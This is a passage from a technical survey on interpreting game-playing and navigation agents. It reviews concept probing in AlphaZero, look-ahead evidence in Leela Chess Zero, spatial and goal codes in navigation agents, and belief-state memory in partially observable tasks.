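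"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used regression to predict the network's value estimate from human chess concepts at different points in training. When the inputs were only the differences in the numbers of each piece, by about 128,000 training steps the regression weights had settled near the values that human players give the pieces. When the inputs were six of Stockfish's broader concepts, material mattered early. King safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps, around when probes for them began to improve sharply. Material imbalance had almost no weight in the regression for the trained network. It could be decoded from early layers but not from the last shared layer, which fits the idea that the value estimate does not use it directly.

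The method uses concept values computed by Stockfish and does not use the network's activations. A high weight for king safety therefore shows that the value estimate varies with king safety across these positions, but anything closely correlated with king safety could produce the same result.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, provided some independent evidence. Before seeing the probe results, he examined games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material in complex positions, while the one at 32,000 evaluated it well. The main improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 steps was in king safety. These skills thus appeared in the games in the same order as the concepts gained weight.

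### Stockfish's network and Hex

Later versions of Stockfish also contain a neural network, trained by supervised learning on positions scored by chess engines. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) examines this network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports that probing studies have found human-like concepts in both this network and AlphaZero. The result is less surprising for Stockfish, because the engine scores it learned from reflect some of the same concepts.

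*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applies concept probes to an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex on a 9-by-9 board. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. The concepts are patterns that new players learn, such as the bridge, in which two pieces can connect in either of two ways, so the opponent can't block both with one move. They also allow clear behavioral tests, because a player that uses the bridge should respond to an attack on one link by completing the other. Hex therefore usefully complements chess, where it is often unclear which move a player should make based on a concept like king safety.

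### Concepts without human labels

To look for concepts that nobody had defined in advance, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search to supply the contrast that labels would normally provide. From a given position, the search identifies a best line of play and several inferior ones. Let $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the best line and of an inferior one. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ with few nonzero entries such that

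$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t$$

Such a direction tracks something that the preferred line has more of. Reversing the inequality finds something that the preferred line avoids.

This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered in two ways. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught to a weaker player. They collected positions that satisfied the concept's inequalities and trained an early version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves in some of them. The early version then improved on the concept's other positions more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It also improved more on random positions, so part of the benefit was general. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

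The second filter tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than activations from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

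| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

The grandmasters' improvement is some evidence that the positions chosen for a concept have something in common that a strong player can learn. The evidence is limited because the study had only four players and a few puzzles per concept, and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Schut and colleagues also note that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. Unlike the test with the early version of AlphaZero, the test with grandmasters had no comparison with random positions. A second group that studied random examples of AlphaZero's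 play would have shown how much of the improvement was specific to the concepts.

Even a much larger improvement wouldn't show that the network uses the direction $v$ to choose its moves. The researchers selected $v$ because it distinguishes good lines from bad ones, and they did not edit the activations along it to test whether the network uses it. A larger improvement also wouldn't establish what the concept is. The researchers describe one concept as using tactical threats to exploit weaknesses and improve the placement of pieces, but say this description may be incomplete. The grandmaster who studied that concept went from 0 to 2 correct answers out of 4, and might have learned a different rule that gives the same moves.

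### A move two turns ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) goes further because it includes interventions. It studies only the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It learned by supervision to match search results from an earlier Leela model, rather than from its own games.

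The transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Attention heads pass information between squares, and each head computes how much information every square receives from every other square. The probability of a move depends on the final activations at the squares where it starts and ends.

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's next turn after the opponent's reply. In one of their examples, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, then checkmates with a rook. A network that chose the knight move by looking ahead would need to represent the rook move in some way.

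They chose positions where look-ahead seemed likely to matter. Starting from 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, they used a much smaller network as a filter:

- They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, since simple patterns might be enough to solve it.
- They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave at least 50% to each of those moves.
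- They also required the small network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the continuation was predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. The results therefore show what Leela can do in difficult positions it solves, but not how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

The probe predicts the square $t_3$ where the third move ends from the square $t_1$ where the first move ends:

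$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\big)$$

The probe uses learned matrices $U$ and $V$ to compare the activations $h_{t_1}$ with those at each square $y$, in the same way that an attention head does. On held-out puzzles, its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

The gap shows that training made the third move much easier to decode. But a trained network could encode information that helps predict that move, such as which squares are good for a rook, without calculating the line. A stricter comparison would be to run the probe on a trained network that fails these puzzles, such as the small one.

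### Testing whether Leela uses the future move

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation resampling. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the small network, to target calculations the small network can't do. They then copied activations from the changed board into Leela's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

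In layer 10, copying the activations at the end square of the third move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the end square of the first move, the most influential of the other squares gave an average reduction of only 0.55. The network therefore depends heavily on information at a square that matters only two turns later.

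They also found one attention head, in layer 12, that often carries information from the end square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the single attention value that controls the flow between these two squares to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 attention values to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

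Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece. A knight head, for instance, mostly connects squares a knight's move apart. Blocking such heads from carrying information out of the third move's end square lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that Leela uses these heads to work out what the piece would do once it arrived.

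These interventions make it unlikely that the decoded move is just a by-product. Similarly, editing a Sokoban agent's decoded plan changes its route, but the chess edits mostly weaken the correct move and don't steer the network toward a chosen alternative.

The evidence is also stronger for puzzles in which the opponent's reply ends on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles. The effects were generally weaker in the rest, where blocking the single path in the layer-12 head had less effect than blocking all the other paths. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the whole algorithm, and they tested only one line of play per position.

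### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell for moves further ahead and was low for the seventh, but it was still higher than for an untrained network. Resampling the square of the fifth move affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Probes could also decode the opponent's moves, but resampling the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's moves.

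Cruz also tested whether Leela compares different lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This would be hard to explain if Leela's choice of first move did not depend on later moves.

The mechanism depends on the kind of position. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially when the line ended in checkmate. When the first three moves ended on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The same patterns seemed to apply to later moves in a line, which suggests a reusable mechanism. But Cruz concludes that one can't tell from the results whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

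### Correct moves that the network does not play

Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that Leela fails. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined these puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and found many in which the network seems to compute the right move but then plays another.

Sandmann and colleagues used a version of the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to the activations of an earlier layer. In effect, it shows which move the network would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. They call a puzzle forgotten if a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required Leela to give over 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier correct moves had been played.

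Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles because a middle layer could have found the correct move by luck. The policies read from these layers play much worse than the full network and may simply favor checks and captures. That preference would often give the right answer, since 76.9% of the correct moves in these puzzles were checks and 77.9% were captures. The third move was still decodable, and interventions on it still lowered the probability of the correct first move, though by somewhat less than in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still preferred the correct move after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward layer must have changed the answer.

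In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. The researchers measured which chess concepts each layer favored and found a growing bias toward safe play over aggression in the late layers. Steering the network against this bias recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which is good evidence that the bias contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that the network looks ahead, since making it more aggressive would probably recover some sacrifices even without any look-ahead.

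These puzzles resemble the second explanation for the missed coin, in which an agent has the relevant information but its action doesn't reflect it. An observer could easily mistake this for a difference in goals, because a player that repeatedly passes up checkmate for a quiet move might seem to care more about safety than winning. But Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's training target would have put almost all its weight on the winning move. In 97.0% of cases, the network's own value estimate was also higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after its chosen move. Those estimates came from showing the network each resulting position, so they don't prove that it compared them when it chose its move.

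## Do navigation agents encode where they are and where the goal lies?

Navigation agents often encode where they are, but researchers have usually made this easier, for example by giving the agent its velocity as an input or by adding a training task. There is less evidence that agents encode where the goal is, and in the clearest case the designers gave the agent a code for the goal.

A chess network receives the whole board, but an agent with a first-person view receives only what lies in front of it, and two corridors may look the same. It can work out its position by recognizing landmarks or by adding up its own movements, which is known as path integration. If the agent turns by an angle $\omega_t$ and then moves forward a distance $v_t$, its heading $\theta$ and position $p$ become

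$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\omega_t,\qquad p_t=p_{t-1}+v_t(\cos\theta_t,\ \sin\theta_t)$$

Small errors accumulate, so an agent with imprecise information about its movements also needs an occasional landmark.

The usual names for spatial codes come from research on rodents. A place cell is active when the animal is in one location, and a head-direction cell is active when it faces a particular way. A grid cell is active at many locations that form a regular hexagonal pattern. Researchers call units in an artificial network place-like or grid-like if their activations follow these patterns.

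An agent can encode locations in world-centered (allocentric) coordinates, which are fixed to the surroundings, or in self-centered (egocentric) coordinates, which are relative to its body. Suppose the agent is at $p=(2,2)$ and the goal is at $g=(5,6)$, with the first coordinate running east and the second north. The goal's position is $(5,6)$ wherever the agent goes. The world-centered goal vector is $g-p=(3,4)$, so the goal is 5 units away, about 53° north of east. The self-centered direction also depends on the agent's heading. The goal is about 37° to the right if the agent faces north, and about 53° to the left if it faces east. An agent may encode one of these facts and not the others, so each needs its own probe.

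### Position in a first-person maze

Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, trained agents in five 3D mazes. An agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 or 2 for each piece of fruit on the way. The agent then reappeared at a random place and had to find the goal again, until the episode ended. The goal was fixed in some mazes, but in others it moved between episodes and stayed put within each one, so an agent could gain by remembering where it was.

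The simplest agent had no memory, and a second had a recurrent layer. Both received only color images. A third had two recurrent layers and also received its velocity, previous action and previous reward. During training, it also had to predict the distance to the surfaces in view. After training, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to each agent's late activations to predict which square of the maze the agent was on. The small mazes had 50 possible squares, the large ones 135 and the I-shaped one 77.

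| Maze | No memory | Recurrent | Recurrent, with extra inputs and depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 64.3% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| Large, fixed goal | 55.6% | 80.4% | 94.0% |
| Small, changing goal | 51.8% | 51.1% | 85.5% |
| Large, changing goal | 30.0% | 33.4% | 72.4% |
| I-shaped, changing goal | 42.2% | 87.8% | 62.3% |

Each figure comes from the highest-scoring agent of its type. The agent in the first column has only the current image, so its accuracy shows how much a single image can reveal. In the fixed-goal mazes, adding a recurrent layer raised accuracy by about 25 points, which suggests that the second agent's memory holds information about position that the current image lacks. In the small maze with a changing goal, a recurrent layer alone made no difference. The third agent did much better there, but it differed from the second in several ways, so we can't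 tell which mattered. Mirowski and colleagues did not report probes on the raw images or on untrained networks.

The decoder's uncertainty about the third agent's position rose sharply each time the agent reappeared somewhere new, then fell as the agent moved around. This is further evidence that the agent combines observations.

In most mazes, agents with more decodable positions also scored higher. The exception is the I-shaped maze, where the plain recurrent agent's position could be decoded with 87.8% accuracy and it scored 203, while the third agent's could be decoded with 62.3% accuracy and it scored 269. Opposite branches of this maze look nearly identical, and the goal is in one of its four arms. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that a good agent can use the same policy in both halves, so it doesn't need to encode which half it is in.

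They found some support for this when they plotted the recurrent activations of another high-scoring agent in two dimensions. The plain recurrent agent's activations formed four clusters, one for each goal location. The high-scoring agent's activations formed two main clusters, each combining goals in two diagonally opposite arms that the agent reaches by the same sequence of turns. Its last recurrent layer apparently encodes which way to turn more than where the goal is, although its other recurrent layer may encode the goal's location.

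The agents' behavior also suggests that they retain some information about the goal. In the small maze with a changing goal, the third agent took an average of 14.0 seconds to first find the goal and 7.1 seconds on later trips in the same episode. The agent without memory took 11.0 and 9.9 seconds. But Mirowski and colleagues did not train a probe for the goal's position or direction.

### A code for the goal

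Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, tested whether a grid code could help an agent head straight for a remembered goal. The idea came from neuroscience, where Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, had proposed ways for a brain to calculate the vector between two places from grid cell activity, even when the vector is much longer than the spacing of the largest grid.

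A one-dimensional example shows how such a calculation can work. In a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 11, each square's code can be its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The agent's square, 7, has the code (1, 3), and the goal's square, 10, has the code (1, 2). Subtracting the agent's code from the goal's gives 0 in the cycle of 3 and 3 in the cycle of 4. Each difference alone fits several moves within the corridor, but only a move of 3 squares forward fits both.

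Banino and colleagues first trained a recurrent network to path integrate in a square arena, using simulated rat movements. They used supervised learning, with the correct activity of a set of artificial place and head-direction cells as the target at every step. After 15 seconds of movement, its average position error was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. In the 512-unit layer before the output, 129 units were grid-like, about 10% resembled head-direction cells, and about 9% resembled border cells, which are active near walls.

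The researchers then built this network into an agent. A second recurrent network, trained by reward, chose the actions. This second network received the current activity of the 512 units. Once the agent had found the goal, it also received the goal code, a copy of the units' activity at the moment the agent got there. The agent usually took a direct route back to the goal from wherever it reappeared.

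Banino and colleagues tested in several ways whether the agent used the goal code to compute a vector:

- They replaced the goal code with the code for a random place. The agent went straight there and circled the spot, although there was no goal.
- They trained an agent without the goal code. Its score fell to that of an ordinary agent with no grid network.
- They decoded the distance and world-centered direction of the goal from the second network, just after the agent had reappeared somewhere new. Both were easier to decode than in a control agent that used place cells instead of grid-like units.
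- They silenced a quarter of the units in the goal code. The average score was 126.1 when these were the most grid-like units, and 152.5 when they were random ones. Silencing units that were active in patches but not grid-like gave 151.7.

The first test is the most convincing because a code for a false goal changed where the agent went, in the predicted direction. The difference in the last test is modest. Banino and colleagues point out that the networks had trained with incomplete goal codes, so they could partly adapt. Silencing the grid-like units also reduced the correlation between decoded and true distance to 0.38, compared with 0.45 after silencing random units.

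These tests show that the agent uses a goal code that its designers supplied, but not that reward alone would have led it to form one. An ordinary agent trained only by reward is a better guide to that, and Banino and colleagues included one as a control in mazes with several rooms. Its correlations for distance and direction were 0.57 and 0.66 lower than the grid agent's. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary agent's were at most 0.43 and 0.34. It also scored much lower, with an average of 137 compared with 346.5. There is some reason to blame its poor performance on a poor code for the goal's direction, although the correlation across agents doesn't prove that this was the cause.

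### A map in the memory of a blind agent

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that have no vision. At each step, an agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all relative to where it started. A probe that recovered these values would show only that the network had kept its inputs. The agent does not receive the positions of walls, so it has to find them by bumping into them.

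The agents learned from rewards in virtual copies of real houses. In houses they had never visited, they stopped within 20 cm of the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% would mean always taking the shortest path and failed episodes count as 0%. A hand-written rule for walking toward the goal and following any wall in the way reached only 46%, even when it was always given the better direction to follow the wall.

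Memory was essential. When the researchers cut it to a single step, the agent almost never succeeded, and its performance kept improving as they lengthened the memory to about a thousand steps. Agents trained with memories of up to 256 steps, the longest that was practical, also did worse than the original, so the drop probably wasn't only due to cutting the memory of an agent trained with a longer one.

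A linear probe on the recurrent state predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and a probe on only 10 of the 3,072 activations reached 96%. The agent has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual. Wijmans and colleagues compare the 98% with 50% for random guessing, not with the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

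To find out whether the memory also contained a map, they trained a larger decoder to predict, from the agent's final recurrent state, which parts of the floor within 2.5 meters of its path were free. The score was the area that the decoded and true maps shared, divided by the area that either covered. The score averaged 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same path.

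This comparison shows that training improved the information in memory, but not that the memory contained everything on the decoded maps. When an agent had walked along one wall, for instance, the decoder often added a second wall parallel to it, because it had learned about corridors from other houses. The agent may not have encoded the second wall. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the agent's memory is necessary for the decoded maps but not sufficient.

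They also tested the memory by giving the first agent's final recurrent state to a second agent, which they placed at the same starting point and trained to reach the same goal. In new houses, the second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%. With an empty memory, or one from an untrained network, efficiency was about 13 percentage points lower. The second agent skipped the first one's detours and sometimes cut across floor the first had never crossed. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start.

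The transplant shows that the memory contains information useful for navigation, but the second agent was trained to read it. The second agent is therefore like a very capable probe that outputs a route. The evidence that the first agent uses its own memory comes from shortening that memory.

What the memory retains seems to depend on the task. Decoders could recover where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an error of 1.0 meter, compared with 3.2 meters when they received the memory from a different episode. They were less accurate for detours that had led nowhere. Decoders for future positions beat the baseline only over short periods. Wijmans and colleagues suggest this is because the agent can't encode in advance that it will have to turn back.

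The result did not clearly hold for an agent with a depth camera. The untrained network did slightly better than the trained one on the same map score (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained network did better on a measure that gave free and blocked floor equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues think a sighted agent may need a map less because it can see the obstacles. It might also keep a sparser record, such as which rooms connect, that the decoder was not designed to find.

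### What decides which code an agent learns

In *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) varied both the task and the agent's actions. In the "guidance" task, the goal was an unmarked spot that never moved, and the colors of the walls served as landmarks. In the "aiming" task, the goal was a visible red cylinder that moved every ten trials. The agent had either world-centered actions (moving in one of six fixed directions) or self-centered ones (going forward, turning left, or turning right). It had no memory, but its field of view was 240 degrees.

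When both kinds of action were available, the agent came to prefer world-centered ones for guidance and self-centered ones for aiming. When the researchers allowed only one kind, it could still learn either task, but its units differed:

| Task | World-centered actions | Self-centered actions |
|---|---|---|
| Find the unmarked spot | Place-like units | No place-like units |
| Go to the visible cylinder | Few place-like units | Mostly units for the cylinder's distance and direction from the agent |

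An agent can therefore reach a fixed goal without any place-like units, perhaps by learning what to do for each view. This strategy generalized less well when Vijayabaskaran and Cheng held back a fifth of the starting positions during training. In the guidance task, agents with self-centered actions learned about as quickly as the others but were worse at finding the goal from the new positions, especially in larger arenas.

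They also tested whether the units mattered by adding noise to them. In the guidance task with world-centered actions, noise was most harmful in place-like units. In the aiming task, it was about equally harmful in every type of unit, including those that looked most like a goal code.

Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied small recurrent agents in a simulation of a classic rodent test. The agents had to find a hidden platform that was always in the southeast corner of a square arena. In the main version, the only landmark was a poster on the north wall. They scored each unit by how strongly its activation depended on location and on heading. Agents whose units scored higher on either measure more often went directly to the platform, and the relationship was stronger for heading.

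Liu and Borisyuk suggest that heading mattered more because the platform never moved, so an agent could do well by consistently going southeast. A heading code may be all such an agent needs, but it would help little if the platform moved.

Some of the location codes may also reflect the paths the agents usually took. Many agents circled the arena until they ran into the platform, and the activation maps of their units showed the shape of that circle. A researcher could separate the effect of location from the effect of these habitual paths by placing the agent at evenly spaced positions and headings, as Vijayabaskaran and Cheng did.

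Agents that also had to report which quarter of the arena they were in developed stronger location codes than agents trained on reward alone, and agents that also had to report their heading developed stronger heading codes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied agents that forage for food and water in a 96-by-96 world but see only a 9-by-11 patch of it. A linear decoder could predict an agent's position relative to its starting point from 50–100 steps in the past to 50–100 steps in the future, but its predictions in self-centered coordinates were no better than chance.

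These agents were also trained to predict their position relative to the starting point. Without this extra task, decoding fell to chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The position code therefore came from the extra task. Reward alone did not produce it, even where it would have been useful. Anyone who decodes position from an agent should check whether its training included such a task.

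Designers can also build egocentric and allocentric codes into an agent. *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation* describes an agent with one map of each kind. Together, the maps helped it adapt when the walls and the goal moved. This shows that the two kinds of code can complement each other, but not that an agent would learn both by itself.

### Spatial codes without navigation

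One criticism of using spatial codes to understand a network is that grid-like units may come from the researchers' modeling choices. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained many networks to path integrate under different settings. Most learned the task, but few developed grid-like units, and these depended on specific choices, such as the shape of the place-cell activity that the networks had to reproduce. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, whose models were among those criticized, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that existing theory explained which choices would produce grid-like units.

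The study by Banino and colleagues fits both positions. They retrained their network 100 times and found grid-like units each time, on average 23% of the layer, so the result is stable for their settings. But their targets were also place-cell and head-direction activity, and no grid-like units appeared without regularization, such as randomly silencing half the layer during training. They say they did not design the experiments to explain how grid cells develop in the brain.

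The dispute over the origin of grid-like units matters less for observing an agent than it does for neuroscience. Both sides agree that a network can track its position without such units, so an agent that lacks them may still track where it is. In this agent, the units came from supervised training, so they provide little evidence about what agents learn from reward. Replacing the goal code redirected the agent, and this result doesn't depend on how the grid pattern arose.

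The second criticism applies to more of the evidence. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love fed object-recognition networks views from different places in a virtual room. Many units in these networks resembled place, border and head-direction cells, although the networks had never navigated. Such units appeared even in networks with random weights, and Luo, Mok and Love could decode position from those networks too. They could still decode it after excluding the units that looked spatial.

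This is probably because views from nearby positions look alike. Any network that preserves some of the image will respond similarly at neighboring positions, and a probe can learn to match those responses to places. Studies that decode position from a sighted agent in a familiar room therefore need an untrained network as a baseline. Without one, it's unclear how much of the 64.3% accuracy for the memoryless agent of Mirowski and colleagues is due to training.

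This objection applies less to the path integration results of Banino and colleagues, because their first network received no images and an untrained one had nearly six times the error. The maps of Wijmans and colleagues also beat an untrained baseline, although for their sighted agent the advantage depended on the measure. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng answer the objection differently, by showing that adding noise to place-like units harmed the agent more than adding it to other units. They showed this only for the guidance task, and a unit can look place-like and still serve some other purpose.

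### Probing an agent that is lost

Suppose an agent in a maze with a changing goal finds the goal once, reappears elsewhere, and then wanders. Probing its activations for its position and the goal vector could help explain why.

If the position is decodable and the world-centered goal vector is not, the agent has probably kept track of itself but not of the goal. Some algebra makes this more precise. Let linear probes predict the agent's position and the goal's position from the same activations $h$:

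$$\hat p=W_p h+b_p,\qquad \hat g=W_g h+b_g$$

Suppose two linear probes read a layer's activations $h$, one estimating the agent's position as $\hat p=W_p h+b_p$ and the other the goal's position as $\hat g=W_g h+b_g$. Their difference, $\hat g-\hat p=(W_g-W_p)h+(b_g-b_p)$, is a linear probe for the vector from the agent to the goal, so if both positions can be decoded accurately, the vector can be too. If a well-trained linear probe fails on the vector but another succeeds on the agent's position, then that layer does not encode the goal's position linearly. The agent may have forgotten the goal's position, never encoded it, or stored it in another layer. Probing for the goal's position at the moment the agent reached it would help distinguish these cases.

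The self-centered direction to the goal also depends on the agent's heading, and a linear probe can't generally compute the required rotation. If this direction is the only thing the probe can't decode, the agent may have all the information it needs without having computed which way to turn.

A missing goal vector does not always explain why an agent wanders, because some agents don't need one. The agent in the I-shaped maze could return to the goal by repeating a sequence of turns. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* describes agents that combine a vector-based strategy with one based on transitions between places. If an agent that finds its way also lacks a decodable vector, then the missing vector is only weak evidence for why another agent gets lost.

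In the reverse case, the goal vector is decodable but the position is not. We might expect this of an agent that can see the goal, such as one trained on the aiming task, because it doesn't need to encode where it is in the room. If it fails to arrive, a likely reason is that a wall blocks the straight line to the goal and the agent has not found a way around. The researcher should then probe for the first step of the shortest route as well as for the straight-line direction.

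Two conditions must hold before we can trust a decoded goal vector. First, the goal must move between episodes. If $g$ is fixed, $g-p$ depends only on the agent's position $p$, so the probe may be decoding only position. Second, the test data must include moments when the agent is heading away from the goal. A competent agent usually moves toward the goal, so a probe could otherwise score well by decoding the agent's next move. In the cheese maze, channels that seemed to encode the direction to the cheese mostly encoded the direction to the corner when the two differed.

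Even a vector that passes both checks may not affect where the agent goes. A researcher can test this as Banino and colleagues did, by replacing the code with the code for another place. If the agent goes to that place, it was using the code, and the original code may have pointed to the wrong place. If the agent still wanders, it may have encoded the right direction without using it.

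## What do agents with memory retain about things they cannot see?

Agents with memory often retain hidden facts that affect their reward, such as which object they saw at the start of an episode, and they tend to lose facts that don't affect it. The best evidence comes from small tasks, where researchers can calculate what an ideal observer would know. The evidence from large multiplayer games is weaker, because some of the decoded facts may have been on screen.

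A successful probe is stronger evidence for a hidden fact than for a visible one, because it can't be reading the fact from the current image. But the agent's position or recent actions may still reveal the fact. Suppose an agent sees a ball or a key, walks down a corridor, and turns left if it saw the ball and right if it saw the key. After a left turn, a probe can predict "ball" from the view of the left arm, even if the agent has forgotten the ball. To control for this, researchers can train a second probe on the current observation, the agent's position and its last few actions, and measure how much adding the recurrent state improves its predictions. It also helps to probe in the middle of the corridor, where both cases look the same, and to include episodes in which the agent later turns the wrong way.

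### A ball or a key

The November 2026 paper *CORA* probes agents on almost exactly this task, in a gridworld called MemoryS11. The agent has to find an object, walk down a corridor, and choose the matching object from two at the end. An agent without memory chose at random and earned an average reward of about 0.5. The table compares the paper's own agent with one that uses Mamba2, a general-purpose memory network. Each figure is an average over five trained agents.

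| Agent | Accuracy of probe for the object | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commoner object | 51.6% | |
| Mamba2 | 79.3% | 76.0% |
| CORA | 98.8% | 95.7% |

The probes read only the final hidden state, when the agent has already made its choice and the chosen object is probably in view. Average return on this task is close to the share of episodes in which the agent chooses correctly, so a probe that read only the chosen object would have an accuracy close to the average return, as both probes did. The paper reports no probe on the final observation, so we can't tell how much of the probes' accuracy comes from memory.

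The CORA result also says little about what reward teaches an agent to remember, because the designers fixed the memory's update rule:

$$m_{t+1}=x_t+\gamma\,C\,m_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the encoded observation, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and both the encoding and the matrix $C$ are fixed. Everything the agent sees enters the memory and fades by 5% per step, so after 13 steps, about the length of an episode, an observation still has about half its original weight. Training can change what the memory holds only by changing where the agent goes and looks. If a probe failed on this agent, it would most likely be because the agent never looked at the object. Mamba2 learns what to store, so its 79.3% is more relevant to other agents, but that figure had a standard deviation of 16 points across training runs.

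### Belief states

Often an agent can't know a hidden fact for certain. The most it can have is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given everything it has observed and done. The word "belief" implies no awareness here. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s')=\eta\,O(o\mid s')\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

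$T$ is the probability that the hidden state changes from $s$ to $s'$, $O$ is the probability of the observation in state $s'$, and $\eta$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In a standard test problem called Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can take a small penalty to listen before opening one. Suppose a sound comes from the correct side 80% of the time. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. One sound from the left raises this to 0.80, and a second raises it to 0.94. A sound from the right then lowers it back to 0.80. An agent that has heard left, left, right should therefore act exactly like one that has heard a single sound from the left, so it can forget the sounds and keep only the belief.

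A very simple memory can be enough to track a belief. In Tiger, each sound raises or lowers the log-odds of one side by $\log 4$, so the agent only needs a running total. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that if the hidden state changes deterministically, a linear recurrent memory can exactly reproduce the numbers that a softmax turns into the belief. The proof shows that a simple network can hold a belief state, but not that training on reward leads a network to learn one.

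In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained several types of recurrent network to predict the future reward of each action, and measured the mutual information between the hidden state and the correct belief. Their estimates are lower bounds. In one task, the agent's first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a 50-step corridor. A complete belief contains 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. No network below 5 bits earned the maximum return.

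Most of those 6.5 bits describe the agent's position. The task has 51 positions and two possible sides for the treasure. Position can account for up to 5.67 bits, and an agent that always walks forward can work it out by counting steps. At least 0.83 bits must therefore concern the treasure's side, out of a possible 1 bit. With a 100-step corridor, the best networks reached about 7.0 of 7.66 bits, which guarantees only 0.34 bits about the treasure. The agent's reliable turns toward the treasure are better evidence in that case that it remembers the side.

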